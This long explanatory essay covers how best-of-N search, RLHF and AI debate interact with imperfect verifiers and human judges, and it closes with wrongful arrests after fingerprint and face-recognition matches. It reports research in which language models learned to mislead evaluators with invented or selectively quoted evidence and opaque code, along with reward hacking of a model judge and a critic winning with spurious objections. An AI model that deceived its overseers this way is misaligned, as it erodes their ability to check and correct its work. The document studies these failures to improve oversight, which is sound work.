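Increasing N in best-of-N sampling with a reward model has much the same effect as raising a pass mark, although the method has no fixed one. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed this using the verifier's *ROC curve*, which plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted at every possible pass mark. They proved that, for any one question, the accuracy of best-of-N depends only on this curve and on how often the model generating the answers is right.

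As N grows, accuracy approaches the same kind of ceiling as before, but with τ/f measured only at the highest pass marks. In the easier problem, where 20 percent of attempts are right, a pass mark that accepts 90 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones gives a ceiling of 82 percent. But if right and wrong answers are equally likely to get the highest scores, the best of a huge number of samples will be right only 20 percent of the time, no better than a random answer. If right answers were instead 100 times as likely to score that high, the figure would be 96 percent.

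With only two samples, the top of the verifier's score range hardly matters. Accuracy is p² + 2p(1 − p)A, where p is the chance that a sample is right and A is the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. A is a common overall measure of a verifier but, like the averages that Gui and colleagues criticized, it mostly reflects ordinary answers.

Small searches are therefore a poor guide to large ones, as Gui and colleagues also found. Dorner and colleagues proved that, however many samples have been tested, the results can be almost equally consistent with accuracy eventually approaching zero or 100 percent. In their experiments on a set of school mathematics problems, a small and a large language model used as verifiers were equally good at choosing among a few answers, but a gap appeared as the number of answers grew.

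When answers are simply right or wrong, more samples can lower accuracy only if answers in some higher range of scores are right less often than those in a lower range. Iyengar's results show how much the accuracy of top-scoring answers can vary between subjects. He compared accepting answers by the verdicts of language-model judges with choosing the answer that had the highest combined score from many verifiers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the top-scoring answer was right 86 to 93 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent using the judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it was right only about 43 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 49 percent using a single judge's verdict.

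### When more models make the same mistake

*Majority voting* needs no verifier because it returns the model's most common answer. Iyengar tested it on 128 competition mathematics problems, using 10,000 answers to each from Llama 3 8B, a small language model. At least one answer was right for 98 percent of the problems, but majority voting was right for only about 43 percent. If the model's most common answer is wrong, taking more samples makes majority voting more likely to return it.

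The right answers were also spread very unevenly across the problems. The model was right on 27 percent of attempts, so if every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have included a right answer 96 percent of the time. The actual figure was 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

Gemma 7B tended to fail on the same problems as Llama 3 8B, with a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates. Dividing the attempts between the two models therefore raised success by only 1.6 percentage points, compared with about 5 if their failures had been unrelated. Many of the shared failures probably occurred because the problems were hard, not because the models share a particular weakness, but adding a second model helps less in either case.

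Judges share errors too. A third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. The average judge accepted 51 percent of the wrong answers, so if the judges' mistakes had been unrelated, only about 15 percent of the wrong answers would have been accepted by six or more.

Asking more judges makes matters worse if, as with the panel of face checkers described earlier, a majority vote raises the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of right and wrong answers that one judge accepts, and Tₖ and Fₖ the shares that a majority of k judges accepts. The vote lowers the ceiling on accuracy exactly when

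Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁

A higher false acceptance rate doesn't necessarily lower the ceiling on accuracy, which is the share of accepted answers that are right. In one of Iyengar's examples, a large panel raises the false acceptance rate from 47 to 60 percent but also raises the true acceptance rate from 60 to 100 percent. If 40 percent of all answers are right, the ceiling rises from 46 to 53 percent.

On MATH-500, using nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent, a factor of 1.05, and the acceptance of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent, a factor of 1.03. The condition was therefore only narrowly met. The ceiling fell on 61 percent of the problems, but its average and the share of problems the system got right hardly changed.

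On GPQA, the same change cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the rate for right answers by 7 percent. With 64 candidate answers, it improved accuracy by 4.8 percentage points. Most wrong answers presumably fooled only a minority of judges, so a vote could reject them. Iyengar's formula predicted a gain of 10 points when he used the judges' average error rates. This was too high because the judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question. When he instead used their verdicts on each question in a small trial, the formula predicted 4.6 points.

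### Limiting the search

If strong searches find the verifier's mistakes, one remedy is to search less hard. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilization*, which picks a random answer from, say, the top-scoring 1 percent instead of taking the highest-scoring one. With that cutoff, any kind of answer is at most 100 times as likely to be picked as it is to appear among the model's ordinary answers.

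This also gives a guarantee about the later confirmation. Suppose that one ordinary answer in 100,000 is harmful and would fool a human reviewer. After quantilization, at most one answer in 1,000 will be harmful in this way, even if the reward model makes all the same errors as the reviewer. Taking the best of a million answers offers no such protection, because the harmful answers may rank first, like the convincing fakes described earlier.

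It is hard to know how rare such answers are to begin with. To be 95 percent confident that they make up less than one in 100,000, someone would have to examine about 300,000 ordinary answers without finding any, and would need a better way of recognizing them than the reviewer has.

Limiting N has a similar effect, since taking the best of 100 answers also can't make any kind of answer more than 100 times as common. Under the same limit, quantilization's answers score slightly higher, with an average percentile of 99.5 compared with 99.0 for the best of 100.

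*Soft best-of-N* also adds some randomness. It draws N answers and picks each with a probability proportional to e^(β × score), where the score is the answer's percentile from 0 to 1. If β is zero, the choice is random, and as β grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. Aminian and colleagues show that its KL divergence can't exceed

log(N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−β)))

This is never more than β. When β is 3, the search is therefore never stronger than taking the best of about 54 answers, however many the model writes. In an experiment with prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, ordinary best-of-N made the replies worse at large N when the reward model was weak, and the soft version reduced the damage. The theory gives less reason to use the soft version with an accurate reward model, because the highest-scoring answer, which the soft version sometimes passes over, is then usually the best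 one.

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary best-of-N needs replacing. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that it can be far from optimal. They assume that the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers, ε, has been measured. If the error is concentrated in the highest-scoring answers, the error on the top-scoring answer can be as large as √N times ε.

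Suppose a reward model scores answers from 0 to 1. It is exactly right about 99.75 percent of them, but gives a perfect score to the other 0.25 percent, which are worthless. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.05. But if only those worthless answers get perfect scores, the highest-scoring of 400 answers has a 63 percent chance of being worthless. With 2,000 answers, the chance is 99 percent.

A small N avoids answers that the reward model overrates but may also miss good ones. Huang and colleagues show that, even with the ideal N, the worst-case loss shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), where ε is the reward model's error, while the best possible method achieves ε. Making the reward model 1,000 times more accurate might therefore reduce best-of-N's loss by a factor of only 100. Their alternative picks an answer at random, with a probability that rises with how far its score exceeds a cutoff.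 This limits how much more likely any answer can become, however many are generated. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while their method's accuracy did not fall.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) is more favourable to best-of-N. Sriraman and Block judge a method by its *win rate*, the chance that its answer is better than an ordinary one, and a reward model by how often it ranks two ordinary answers in the wrong order. Best-of-N is optimal by these measures if N is well chosen. They also point out that best-of-N with the best N mostly did better than the more complicated method in the experiments by Huang and colleagues.

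The two results are compatible because they measure success differently. A win rate counts a disastrous answer as one loss, the same as an answer that is slightly worse than usual. That may be reasonable for comparing chatbot replies, but average quality is a better measure when some mistakes are much more harmful than others. In both papers, best-of-N does harm when N is too large. The favourable result therefore depends on finding a good N, and the work of Dorner and colleagues suggests that small trials may not reveal it.

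Another approach is to search just as hard but penalize unusual answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal response to ordinary answers. Its predictions tend to be worse for unusual answers, so they subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score that grows with the prediction error. The table gives each method's highest accuracy at any number of samples, followed by its accuracy with 512.

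| Problems | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Reward model with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 82.6%, then 81.1% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 12.3%, then 10.1% |
| Varied reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 22.9%, then 22.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

The penalty greatly reduced the damage on school mathematics, although accuracy still fell slightly from its peak. On the harder problems, the penalty worked better without the reward model. Yu and colleagues had trained the penalty only on school mathematics, so the harder problems were also unlike its training data, but it did not lead the search towards answers that merely looked good.

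In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The answer had also ignored the required format, which probably contributed to its large penalty. Because the penalty is for unusual answers, it may reject a correct but original solution and accept a common mistake that most judges would miss.

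## Experiments with human judges and AI debate

A search against a reward model does little damage if whoever checks the result can see that it is wrong, but it is more dangerous if wrong answers that the reward model scores highly also fool people.

### Answers trained for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They retrained small language models using *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to write answers that a reward model scores highly. The models were retrained for two tasks: answering a question about a story by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice, and writing a short program.

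The training used stand-ins for the evaluators' approval. For the stories, one reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study mostly ran a few simple tests of their own. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as different evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

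Thirty-five experienced readers evaluated answers, with three minutes for each, and could consult the story. Ten students of computing or electronics evaluated programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer or program came from before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
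|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

The share of right answers barely changed. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. If about 35 percent of the programs were right both times, these figures imply that an approval's likelihood ratio fell from about 2.2 to 1.2. In the first row, evaluators were less accurate than a coin toss after training. If half of those answers were right, approval had become slight evidence that an answer was wrong.

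The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But the retrained model's programs were hard to read and often passed every test the evaluators thought of. On the stories, its arguments included invented or selectively quoted evidence, and its arguments for wrong answers no longer contradicted themselves. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness misled people far less often.

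Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for this experiment. It cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions became unanswerable, by a language model's estimate. The reward models did not see the story at all. When the critics gave both models the full stories and used a newer language model that reasoned before answering, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate, because real evaluators can't check long texts either.

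The original story experiment therefore resembles a face search of a database that doesn't contain the culprit. The model could rarely work out the right answer, so it could raise its score mainly by arguing more convincingly for a guess. This makes the experiment poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people, though it is still useful for understanding what happens when a search for approval can't find the right answer.

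The critics did not repeat the human evaluation and reran only the version with general preferences. In the programming task, the code cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions, though a strict length limit on programs may have encouraged the dense style that confused evaluators.

The evaluators had evidence that the reward model lacked, but this did not protect them. The stories were roughly 3,700 words long, and an ordinary reader reads about 700 words in three minutes. The evaluators' check was independent of the search only to the extent that they found the relevant passage.

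*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80 percent of a model's responses received the top rating, but on one benchmark the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and misleading half-truths. The experiment did not measure whether this language persuaded people of anything false.

### One persuasive adviser or two

An opponent might expose the tricks that fooled these evaluators. To test this, researchers compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. The consultant usually has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

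In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the judges could not read the story, but a program checked every quotation against it and marked the genuine ones. The researchers selected the 21 judges in the final test for their agreement with other judges and the quality of their explanations.

| Help the judge received | Accuracy of people | Accuracy of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
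| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

The human judges' most common mistake in debates was to side with the dishonest debater after the honest one had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Better debaters might therefore have helped the judges. But this test can't show how people respond to more or less persuasive debaters, because every debater used the best of 16 arguments.

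Khan and colleagues did vary persuasiveness for language-model judges, by taking the best of up to 32 arguments. GPT-4-Turbo chose the arguments and was also the main judge, so the search used the judge's own preferences. Greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate with one adviser and more accurate with two debaters. More persuasive debaters also made judges from other model families more accurate, which suggests that the search wasn't only exploiting quirks of GPT-4-Turbo. Searching more than 16 arguments didn't make the debaters more persuasive, possibly because the researchers changed a sampling setting for the largest search.

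Part of the decline in accuracy with one adviser comes from the experimental design, in which half of the advice is wrong. If a judge accepts a share T of the right advice and a share F of the wrong advice, accuracy is (T + 1 − F)/2. An adviser that always persuades the judge makes both T and F equal to 1, so accuracy falls to 50 percent. Real advisers usually choose what to recommend and are right more than half of the time.

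*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) made this fairer comparison. On questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, the adviser chose the right answer 84 percent of the time. But the judges, all language models, were about as likely to accept its choice when it was wrong as when it was right. Their agreement therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it added nothing to the adviser's accuracy. When an opponent argued against the adviser, the judges caught many more wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more right ones.

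Across nine tasks and four judges, debate beat an adviser with a randomly assigned answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped all but the weakest judge when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but otherwise the gain was small or absent. Judges who could read the text did better than those who relied on a debate about it.

The search in these experiments covered only four arguments. The debater model wrote them and picked the one it rated most persuasive. This seems to have made debaters more persuasive without making judges noticeably more accurate, so Khan and colleagues' result may not apply to every task.

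A single adviser can also be useful. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people without it. But the assistant had not been told to defend a wrong answer.

### Debates with nothing to hide

More recent experiments have tested debate with no text hidden from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved programming problems and visual puzzles, and a second copy of it could criticize the solution or agree with it. The judge saw the whole problem. In three of five pairings of debaters and judges, adding the critic lowered the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed its rate of rejecting correct ones.

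The other two pairings showed no benefit. In those, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because an objection that nobody checks only adds a second opinion. If a critic says that a program fails on an empty list, the judge can check by tracing what the program would do.

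*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested human judges on questions about obscure scientific and technical developments. About half began with a false belief about the topic. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

The percentages imply that only 92 people judged the debates. A group that size has about a one in eleven chance of reaching 57.6 percent or more by guessing. Some of the improvement may also have come from initial accuracy being low by chance. So the experiment gives some evidence that debate improves people's answers, but much weaker evidence that people can then be trusted to pick the right one. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave a final accuracy of 65 percent.

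Results for language-model judges varied widely. Without instructions to adopt a false belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 percent. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found the opposite ranking of people and models. In debates about COVID-19, language models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for human judges.

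None of these experiments selected arguments for their persuasiveness. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, came closer. They generated debates about detective stories and then rewrote one side's arguments to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to early information. They then ran a small search with six language models as stand-ins for people, keeping a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one model towards the rewritten side and moved none away.

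The 369 human judges shifted towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The rewritten side accused the real culprit in half of the rewritten debates and an innocent suspect in the other half, so the shift reflects the rewriting rather than which side was right. No technique had a statistically significant effect by itself.

This may exaggerate the danger in a real debate, where the opponent could answer the rewritten arguments and point out the new fallacies. In the experiment, the researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged. Judges who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for other judges. An opponent who pointed out the technique might therefore have reduced the shift.

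Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second, which suggests that speaking first is a large advantage. But the experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so some of the difference may come from the stories themselves.

### Training against the judge

Choosing among finished arguments is a weaker search than training a model to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker language model's verdicts as the reward. They used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

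When the solver trained alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge got worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. When the same model also learned to act as a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for the solver alone and 77.3 percent for a solver trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between those two.

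The stability of accuracy after the peak matters more than the small gain at the peak. Without known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so it is valuable if further training does little harm. Some of this stability may be due to gentler training, because the debate version used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver.

The result also depended on limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured length, so the judge rejected good solutions along with bad ones. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think a model will probably learn to exploit the judge in this way unless developers restrict the debaters. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate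 but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

### Why persuasion helps in some experiments and misleads in others

The table compares the experiments that selected or trained for approval.

| Experiment | What the search changed | Whose approval it used | What the judge could check | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Answers and programs, by training | Reward models and simple tests | The story, or the program's behaviour | More false acceptance |
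| Khan and colleagues, one adviser | Arguments, best of up to 32 | A model, usually the judge itself | Verified quotations | Less accurate |
| Khan and colleagues, debate | Arguments, best of up to 32 | A model, usually the judge itself | Verified quotations | More accurate |
| Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, debate | Arguments, best of 4 | The debater model | Verified quotations, or the whole question | Little change |
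| Liu and colleagues | One side's rhetoric | Six language models | Only the two accounts | Shift towards the rewritten side |
| Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, solver alone | Solutions, by training | The judge itself | The mathematics | Less accurate |
| Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, debate | Solutions and short critiques, by training | The judge itself | The mathematics | Accuracy held up |

Having an opponent explains part of the difference. Khan and colleagues used the same stories, checked quotations and method of selecting arguments with one adviser as with two, yet greater persuasiveness had opposite effects in the two setups. The training experiment with mathematics problems shows a similar contrast. But it matters that both debaters search about equally hard. When Liu and colleagues rewrote only one side's arguments, the verdicts moved towards that side on average.

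Besides an opposing debater, the judge needs some way to settle the disagreement. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, their language-model judge became less accurate both with one adviser and with two debaters. It was most accurate when it saw only quotations. Khan and colleagues had told judges to trust only verified quotations, and the debaters with the most persuasive arguments also quoted more verified text, so searching for persuasive arguments was partly a search for genuine evidence. The ablation used only best-of-16 arguments, so it doesn't show whether persuasiveness would still improve accuracy if debaters couldn't quote the story.

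Unequal access to the text explains why debate helped so much in the story experiments. A judge who hasn't read the story learns useful facts even from a mediocre debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that this advantage mostly disappears when the judge can see everything. Unequal access can't be the whole explanation, however, because the critics in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues reduced false acceptance by noticing flaws the judge had missed, even though the judge saw the whole problem.

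Lack of access to the text also can't explain why Wen and colleagues' evaluators did so badly, since they had the story and Khan and colleagues' judges did not. A short passage that an opponent has picked out may be more useful than a long text that the judge has no time to read.

The models' training may also have made debate look better. Khan and colleagues note that developers had already trained their models to be honest, and that the models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. If lying is harder for a model than telling the truth, the honest side has an advantage that it might not have with models that lack such training.

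Finally, most of the searches were weak. By the formula for best-of-N sampling, the best of 16 arguments has a KL divergence of 1.8, and the best of 32 has 2.5. The best of 60,000 has 10 in the reward-model experiments by Gao and colleagues, where too much searching eventually lowered quality. The mathematics experiment gives more direct evidence of this problem, because its runaway critic learned to win with longer objections even though an opponent was present and the judge could check the mathematics.

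### Larger searches and unknown answers

None of these experiments trained debaters against human judges or showed people arguments that had won a search among thousands. A useful test would vary the number of candidate arguments from one to many thousands, for one side alone and for both, with and without verified quotations. Researchers could use a model to select most of the arguments, since paying people to read them all would be too expensive, but people would have to judge the winners. If their accuracy rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew, the peak would show roughly how many candidates can be searched before people judge that kind of question less accurately.

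All the experiments also used questions with known answers, because researchers couldn't otherwise score the judges. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous. For these questions, the story usually contains a passage that supports the right answer. On a disputed scientific question or a plan for the distant future, the honest side may have no decisive passage to quote, and a judge's mistake may never be discovered.

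A developer who doesn't know the correct answers could still use the judges' confidence to decide which verdicts to trust. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the human judges were at least 75 percent confident on 65 percent of the questions, and they were right on 94 percent of those. In the debates about obscure science and technology, which had no verified quotations, a 75 percent confidence cutoff raised accuracy only from 61 to 74 percent.

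Evaluators' confidence may also become less informative as the search gets stronger. After the model had approval training on the stories, Wen and colleagues' evaluators more often said they were 100 percent confident in a wrong answer.

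## Wrongful arrests after a database match was confirmed

In May 2004 the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, because its fingerprint examiners believed he had touched a bag of detonators linked to the Madrid train bombings that March. Spanish police then found the man who had touched it, so investigators could compare both men's fingerprints with the one on the bag. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) shows in detail how the examiners went wrong.

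### How the FBI matched Mayfield's fingerprint

Spanish police sent photographs of the prints to other countries through Interpol. Terry Green, an FBI examiner, marked seven minutiae on one print and searched the FBI's databases, which covered more than 47 million people. One search returned 20 candidates. Mayfield, whose prints were on file from an arrest as a teenager, ranked fourth. The man who had left the print was not in the database.

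Up to ten minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits, matched in position, direction and the number of ridges between them when the print from the bag was compared with either Mayfield's finger or the finger of the man who had left it. At several of these points, a ridge ended on one man's finger and split on the other's, but the print was too unclear to show whether the ridge ended or split.

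Green asked his unit chief, Michael Wieners, to look at the two prints side by side, and Wieners thought the match looked good. John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience, then verified it, knowing Green's conclusion. Wieners also reviewed the result and agreed. He later admitted that his high regard for the other two had biased him. Two more examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but neither had time to finish, and the identification went ahead despite their doubts.

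Seeing Mayfield's print changed how Green read the print from the bag. He revised the type or position of five of his original seven minutiae to fit Mayfield's print better. Four of those five had been right the first time, as a comparison with the other man's finger later showed. Green also found five more points of agreement, bringing the total from 10 to 15, but none of the five existed on that man's finger. The upper left part of the print didn't match Mayfield's at all, and the examiners explained it as a separate touch, perhaps by someone else.

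FBI agents then watched Mayfield around the clock and secretly searched his home and office. They found nothing that tied him to the bombings. He had no record of foreign travel and his passport had expired. Both facts should have counted against the match, but the FBI told the court that he might have travelled under a false name. Agents had drafted a statement about "the likelihood of false travel documents" before they searched his home, and the witnesses the Office of the Inspector General questioned could point to no evidence for this claim except the fingerprint.

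On April 13 the Spanish police reported that Mayfield's prints did not match. Two days later the FBI laboratory had not asked them why and was still "absolutely confident". Wieners flew to Madrid to explain the identification. The Spanish examiners acknowledged eight similarities but pointed to the upper left part of the print and other differences, and agreed to look again. In its affidavit to the court, the FBI said that the Spanish examiners were believed to be satisfied with the identification.

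The FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6 as a material witness, someone a court can detain to secure his testimony. On May 19 Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed expert, testified that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, Spanish police told the FBI that it belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Mayfield left jail the next day, after two weeks.

### Which of these confirmations were independent

Massey and Wieners both knew the earlier conclusion and looked at the same two prints as Green. Since Wieners began leading his unit in 2001, it had made thousands of identifications, and he had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier. This could mean that the first examiners were very careful, or that the verifiers caught few of their mistakes.

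Moses had no FBI colleagues to please, so the Office of the Inspector General saw his agreement as a reason to doubt that the FBI's verification procedure had caused the error. But he knew the FBI's conclusion, so we can't infer from his mistake whether a blind examiner would have made it. He later explained that eight agreeing minutiae had swayed him because he had never seen or read of two people sharing so many. That reasoning might be sensible if the police had found the suspect in some other way, but it is much less so when software picked him out of 47 million people because his minutiae were similar.

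The Spanish examiners also knew the FBI's conclusion and used the same prints, yet they got the right answer. A check that uses the same evidence as the search can still catch an error if the checker takes mismatches seriously.

Their identification of Daoud had much better support. They found him through documents in the ruins of an apartment where bombing suspects had blown themselves up, not by searching for a similar fingerprint. Daoud's middle finger matched the print at 14 points, including the part that hadn't fitted Mayfield, and his thumb matched a second print on the bag. An innocent man whose middle finger happens to resemble the culprit's is no more likely than anyone else to have a matching thumb. Even so, Green continued at first to think the print was Mayfield's, and the FBI did not formally attribute it to Daoud until July.

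### Face searches that a person confirmed

Wrongful arrests after face searches differ mainly in how much the person who confirmed the match knew apart from the picture. In Nijeer Parks's case, the person who confirmed the match knew nothing else. In January 2019 a shoplifter at a hotel in Woodbridge, New Jersey, gave the police a fake driving licence and fled. A face search on the licence photograph led to Parks, and a detective then compared that photograph with one of Parks, relying on the same evidence as the software. Parks had been about 30 miles away and had a receipt from sending money there. Fingerprints and DNA from the scene also suggested that the shoplifter was someone else.

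White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, describes how software matched Robert Williams's driving licence to security video from a Detroit shop. Police then showed a photo lineup to a security contractor who worked for the shop, and she picked Williams. She had seen the thief only on the video, so her choice was not the eyewitness identification it resembled. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 without checking for an alibi. At about the time of the theft, he had posted a video of himself driving home from work.

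Christopher Gatlin spent more than a year in jail for an attack on a security guard at a railway station near St. Louis. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that police had searched a database with a blurry image of a man whose hood and surgical mask hid much of his face. The guard picked Gatlin from a lineup, but a brain injury had left the guard with almost no memory of his attackers, and the detective steered him away from other photographs. The police had no other evidence connecting Gatlin to the attack.

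In 2019 a man in Detroit grabbed a teacher's phone while the teacher was filming a fight. The teacher, who had seen the man in person, later picked Michael Oliver from a lineup. Oliver has tattoos along both arms, but the man in the video had no visible tattoos. The detective, Donald Bussa, also handled the Williams case.

The victim who identified Porcha Woodruff probably had the best view of any witness in these cases, because he had spent time with a woman involved in robbing him and taking his car in Detroit in January 2023. Police ran a face search on video from a petrol station, and he picked Woodruff from a lineup that used an eight-year-old mugshot. She was eight months pregnant when officers arrested her about two weeks after the robbery, but the woman in the video showed no sign of pregnancy.

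Tattoos and pregnancy are part of a person's appearance, but the software had compared only faces. Checking for them would therefore have tested the match almost as independently as checking an alibi, and police could have done it before making an arrest. The victim's memory of the woman was also separate from the video, but the victim could still have mistaken Woodruff for her if the two really looked alike.

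### The Detroit settlement

Williams sued the city, which agreed in June 2024 to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) contains the agreement, which the court can enforce for four years.

Metro Times reports that an earlier Detroit policy had forbidden arrests based only on a match. The settlement also forbids arrests based only on a match and a lineup. Before police hold a lineup, a supervisor must make sure that there is reliable evidence, independent of the face search, that the suspect committed the crime. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* describes a lineup based solely on a face search as "rigged", and blames this practice for every known wrongful arrest of this kind in Detroit.

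Several other rules would have prevented mistakes in these cases. Only someone who saw the suspect in person may view a lineup, which would have excluded the shop's contractor. The officer who shows the photographs must not know which one is the suspect. This would have stopped the detective in Gatlin's case from steering the witness. Officers may use face searches only for serious violent crimes and certain home invasions, which rules out the searches for the stolen watches and the teacher's phone.

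Some of the safeguards are weaker than they look. A second examiner and a supervisor must approve each match, but the rules don't require them to work without knowing the first examiner's conclusion. The rules also bar the lineup from including the photograph that the search returned, but using a different photograph doesn't protect a suspect who looks like the culprit.

Under the rules, officers should also avoid fillers who closely resemble the suspect, including people found by face searches, so they can't follow Wells's suggestion to take fillers from a face search in a distant place. An innocent lookalike would therefore still stand out in a Detroit lineup. His main protection is that police need evidence before they hold the lineup, but the rules don't specify how strong that evidence must be.

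The report to the detective must warn that any match is false if the culprit has no photograph in the database. It must also give the number and dates of any other photographs of the suspect in the database. If the software matched an old photograph of the suspect but ranked his recent ones much lower, the match may be a coincidence. According to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), police and prosecutors must also tell defence lawyers when they have used facial recognition as evidence.

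### Rulings and cases of 2025 and 2026

Telling officers that a match is only a lead has not worked well. In a letter about police policy, the ACLU of Maryland wrote that officers in most of the known cases had received such a warning and made the arrest anyway. Officers can also respond to the warning by going straight to a lineup. In 2025, a face search led New York police to Trevis Williams in an indecent exposure case. They told the detective that the match was not enough for an arrest, then put Williams in a photo lineup, where the victim picked him. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone's location data placed him miles away.

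In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud. He had shown that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and that the detective did not have automatic immunity at this stage. The ruling warns officers who don't investigate further after a match, but it doesn't settle the harder question of whether a witness who picks a lookalike has corroborated anything.

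Other lawsuits are continuing. US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years.

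### Why these cases give no error rate

We can't turn that count into an error rate, because nobody knows how many arrests followed correct matches or how many innocent people have been unable to prove their innocence. Police don't always disclose that they used a face search, so some defendants may not know there was a match to challenge.

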